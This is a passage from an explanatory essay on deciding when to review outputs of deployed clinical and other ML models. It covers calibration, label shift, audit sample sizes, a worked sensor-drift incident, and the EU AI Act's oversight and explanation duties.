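| 5 | 2.5% | Review everything | 50,000 | 50,000 |
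| 20 | 10% | Review flagged records only | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| 50 | 25% | Review nothing | 96,000 | 96,000 |

The flag contains the same information in all three rows, but it changes the decision only when the threshold lies between 4% and 20%. If an error costs 200, this range corresponds to a review cost between 8 and 40. A hospital whose reviews cost much less or much more than that doesn't need the detector.

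The rule applies to each output, so the average error rate for a large group can mislead. Suppose a review costs 30, which makes the threshold 15%. If the 100 most unusual of the 500 flagged records have an error rate of 50% and the other 400 have one of 12.5%, the hospital should review only the 100, even though the average across all 500 is 20%.

Real reviewers also miss errors and overturn correct outputs. If a reviewer catches a share s of the errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs, and both kinds of mistake cost c, the rule becomes

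$$p>\frac{r/c+f}{s+f}$$

In Nguyen and colleagues' bird experiment, people who saw examples from rival species caught 49% of wrong labels and rejected 20% of right ones. With these rates, a review threshold of 10% rises to about 43%. The flagged records have an error rate of 20%, so reviewing them is no longer justified. Trained clinicians may do much better on their own patients, but a hospital has to measure both rates, s and f, to know.

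### Why the error rate has to be calibrated

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so that about 20% of the outputs given a 20% chance of error are wrong. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. A score that ranked every wrong output above every right one would have an AUROC of 1 even if all its values were between 0.98 and 0.99.

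Calibration can also get worse while the ranking stays good. Guan and colleagues describe research on seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but their probabilities drifted away from the real rates. The reviewers also give the example of a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. If this is the only difference between the hospitals (label shift), the correct odds are

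$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.10/0.90}=2.25\times\text{old odds}$$

A patient with a predicted risk of 8% actually has a risk of about 16%. If the second hospital starts extra monitoring at 10%, it will wrongly leave her out. Every patient's odds rise by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC don't change.

The same arithmetic applies to methods that predict errors from a model's internals. Huang and colleagues judged their methods by AUROC, on test sets in which half the outputs were wrong. Suppose 90% of the outputs with a certain low score in such a set were wrong, which is odds of 9 to 1. For a model that is wrong 4% of the time in use, the chance of error at that score would be about 27%. With a review threshold of 30%, a team that relied on the 90% figure would review outputs it should have accepted.

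A team can calibrate any score by sorting a few thousand labelled outputs by that score, dividing them into groups and counting the errors in each. The model's confidence is a sensible score to start with because it takes almost no extra computation. Another score is worth adding if it separates right outputs from wrong ones among outputs with similar confidence. Suppose 7% of the outputs with 90% to 95% confidence are wrong, and the team uses outputs only when the error rate is below 10%. If the rate is 18% for outputs that an out-of-distribution detector flags and 6% for the others, the team should reject the flagged outputs. If the rates are 8% and 7%, the team can use both groups, so the flag doesn't change the decision.

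Like the barometer, a score can pass this test without explaining anything.

### What an explanation adds

An explanation can help a team choose a repair. Suppose half of the 500 flagged records come from a faulty thermometer, and the model gets 36% of them wrong. The other half belong to patients with a rare lung disease, and the model gets 4% of those wrong. Together they give the 20% error rate. Replacing the thermometer could prevent up to 90 of the 100 errors, whereas retraining the model on more patients with the lung disease could prevent at most 10.

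An explanation can also help predict whether an error rate will last. After the hospital replaces the thermometer, the detector flags only the patients with the lung disease, whose error rate is 4%. Staff who still relied on the old error rate of 20% would pay 20 for each review to avoid an expected loss of 8.

For the pneumonia model, even a recent and well-calibrated error rate could be dangerously misleading. As long as doctors ignore its low risk ratings for asthmatic patients and treat those patients quickly, most of them survive, so the ratings look correct in the hospital's records. If the hospital starts to follow the ratings, asthmatic patients will wait longer, more of them will die, and the error rate will rise. Someone who knew why the model links asthma to low risk could predict this, but not from a count of past errors alone.

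### What 400 labels can settle

The decision to keep a model in service depends mainly on its error rate, which a team can estimate by checking a random sample of outputs against the true outcomes. If n outputs are checked and a share p̂ are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{400}}\approx 0.027$$

With 32 errors among 400 outputs, the error rate is 8%, give or take 2.7 points, or between 5.3% and 10.7%. Whether that is precise enough depends on how often doctors are wrong without the model. The hospital should keep the model if they are wrong on 12% of similar patients and withdraw it if they are wrong on 5%. If they are wrong on 10%, the audit doesn't settle the question, and reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 700 labels.

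Detecting a change in the error rate is harder than measuring the rate once, because both measurements are uncertain. If last year's audit of 400 outputs found 5% wrong and this year's finds 8%, the margin of error on the difference is 3.4 percentage points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance. Guan and colleagues define degradation as a fall in performance below its original level by more than a chosen amount. A team that sets that amount at one percentage point and audits 400 outputs will often raise a false alarm.

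The team can use the same labels for the review rule if it samples enough flagged records. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them. With an error rate of 20%, the margin for that group would be 17.5 points, which is too wide to tell whether the group exceeds a 10% threshold. If the team samples 200 flagged and 200 unflagged records, the margin for the flagged group falls to 5.5 points. The margin for the overall rate rises only from 2.1 to 2.6 points if the team weights each group by its real share.

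How often to repeat an audit depends on how fast the model might change. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predict deaths stayed effective for more than a year before gradual decline made retraining necessary. But a supplier can change a model overnight. In another study they cite, researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology examination questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may be ordinary randomness. Because the questions were identical, every shift score for the inputs would have been zero.

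### One incident from alert to repair

Suppose a hospital's risk model has an error rate of 8%, measured on several thousand patients. At the end of February, the dashboard shows a PSI of 0.31 for blood oxygen and 0.12 for age.

The engineer checks the data first. The units are right and no values are missing, but the emergency ward switched to a new type of finger sensor on 1 February. A nurse measures 30 patients with both types, and the new sensors read 3 points lower on average. From then on, the engineer adds 3 points to readings from the new sensors. She doesn't need labels to make this correction, and waiting for them would expose more patients to the fault. But she doesn't yet know whether the low readings caused wrong predictions, or whether something else is also wrong.

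By the end of March, the team knows the outcomes for February's patients. In a random sample of 400, the model was wrong about 48, or 12%, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The error rate has therefore almost certainly risen from its earlier level of about 8%. If it had stayed at about 8%, the team would have had little evidence of harm.

Next, the team looks for the cause of the 4-point rise in the error rate. When it reweights the old records to match the ages of February's patients, the error rate is 8.4%, so older patients account for about 0.4 points of the rise. In the sample, the model was wrong about 29 of the 160 patients with new sensors (18%) and 19 of the 240 with old ones (8%). This difference is consistent with the sensor fault, but also with an outbreak of an unusual infection among patients arriving at the emergency ward.

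To test the suspected cause, the engineer adds 3 points to the 160 low readings and runs the same model again on the same patients. This corrects 18 wrong outputs and makes three right ones wrong. That leaves 33 errors in the sample of 400, or about 8.3%, so the low readings caused most of the rise. If the number of errors had barely changed, the sensors would still have needed correcting, but the team would have had to look for another cause.

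Running the model twice on the same patients also makes the test more sensitive. With separate samples of 400, a fall from 12% to 8.3% would be within the margin of error. With the same patients, only the 21 changed outputs matter, and a split as uneven as 18 to 3 would happen by chance less than 1 time in 500.

### Comparing the evidence

The table compares six kinds of evidence. The labels column lists what a team needs to calculate each one. Converting any of the six into an error rate requires further labels.

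| Evidence | Question it answers | Labels needed | Access needed | Cost | Evidence that it tracks errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scores | Has a feature's distribution changed? | None | Old and new inputs | Very low | Weak for a group of inputs, none for a single output |
| Anomaly attributions | Which features make this record, or the model's error on it, unusual? | None for a detector's score, the true outcome for the model's error | The detector, or the ability to run the model | Low to moderate | Little, since most tests check only whether they find a planted fault |
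| OOD scores | Is this input unlike the training data? | Often none beyond the original training labels | Inputs, outputs or activations | Low | Mixed, and it varies with the kind of unusual input |
| Nearest training examples | Which past cases resemble this one? | Labels of the past cases | Training data, and sometimes activations | Low to moderate | Little, since wrong outputs often have close matches too |
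| Confidence | How strongly does the model favour its answer? | None | Output probabilities | Very low | Often good on familiar inputs, but AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.93 on shifted ones |
| Causal analysis | Did the model reach this output the way it reaches right ones? | A set of verified right answers | Weights and activations | High | Best on 8 of 10 shifted test sets for Huang and colleagues, but close to chance on new kinds of coding task |

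A hospital that buys its model from a supplier can often use only evidence that doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations. It may still do well with the model's confidence scores and a labelled audit. Causal analysis is easier to justify for the model's developer, who can spread its cost over many customers and use the results to repair the model.

### What European law will require

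The European Union's AI Act includes duties that concern both monitoring and explanation. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

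These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

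Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*).

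The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the right to an explanation has no practical effect yet. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), held when the amendment was still a proposal, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has to provide an explanation before then. The final regulation postpones the same rules, so the right should take effect in practice on 2 December 2027.

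A shift score could help to meet Article 14, because a change in a feature's distribution is one kind of anomaly that an overseer should notice. It wouldn't be enough by itself, because an overseer also has to look for "unexpected performance", such as the recovery model's extra errors after the new treatment, which no input score could detect. Shift scores also don't limit over-reliance. A provider would have a stronger case if it supplied a tested error rate for each group of patients, with instructions on when to review an output. The detailed technical standards that could settle what is enough are mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

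A shift score couldn't meet the requirements of Article 86. If a bank refuses someone a loan, a rise in applicants' average age that month explains neither the model's role in the refusal nor the main reasons for it. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government, quotes a recital stating that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

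An anomaly attribution could form part of the explanation when the decision is based on the anomaly score itself. Annex III includes systems used to monitor students for cheating in exams. If a school penalises a student because such a system rated her behaviour as highly unusual, the features that raised the score are among the main elements of the decision. The school would also have to explain how much weight it gave the score and what else it considered.

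Annex III also covers systems that prioritise emergency patients, though a medical model that falls only under Annex I is outside Article 86. Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia model for triage and makes an asthmatic patient wait. An explanation that her history of asthma had lowered her estimated risk would give her grounds for a challenge, but a report that the ward's asthma rate hadn't shifted would not.
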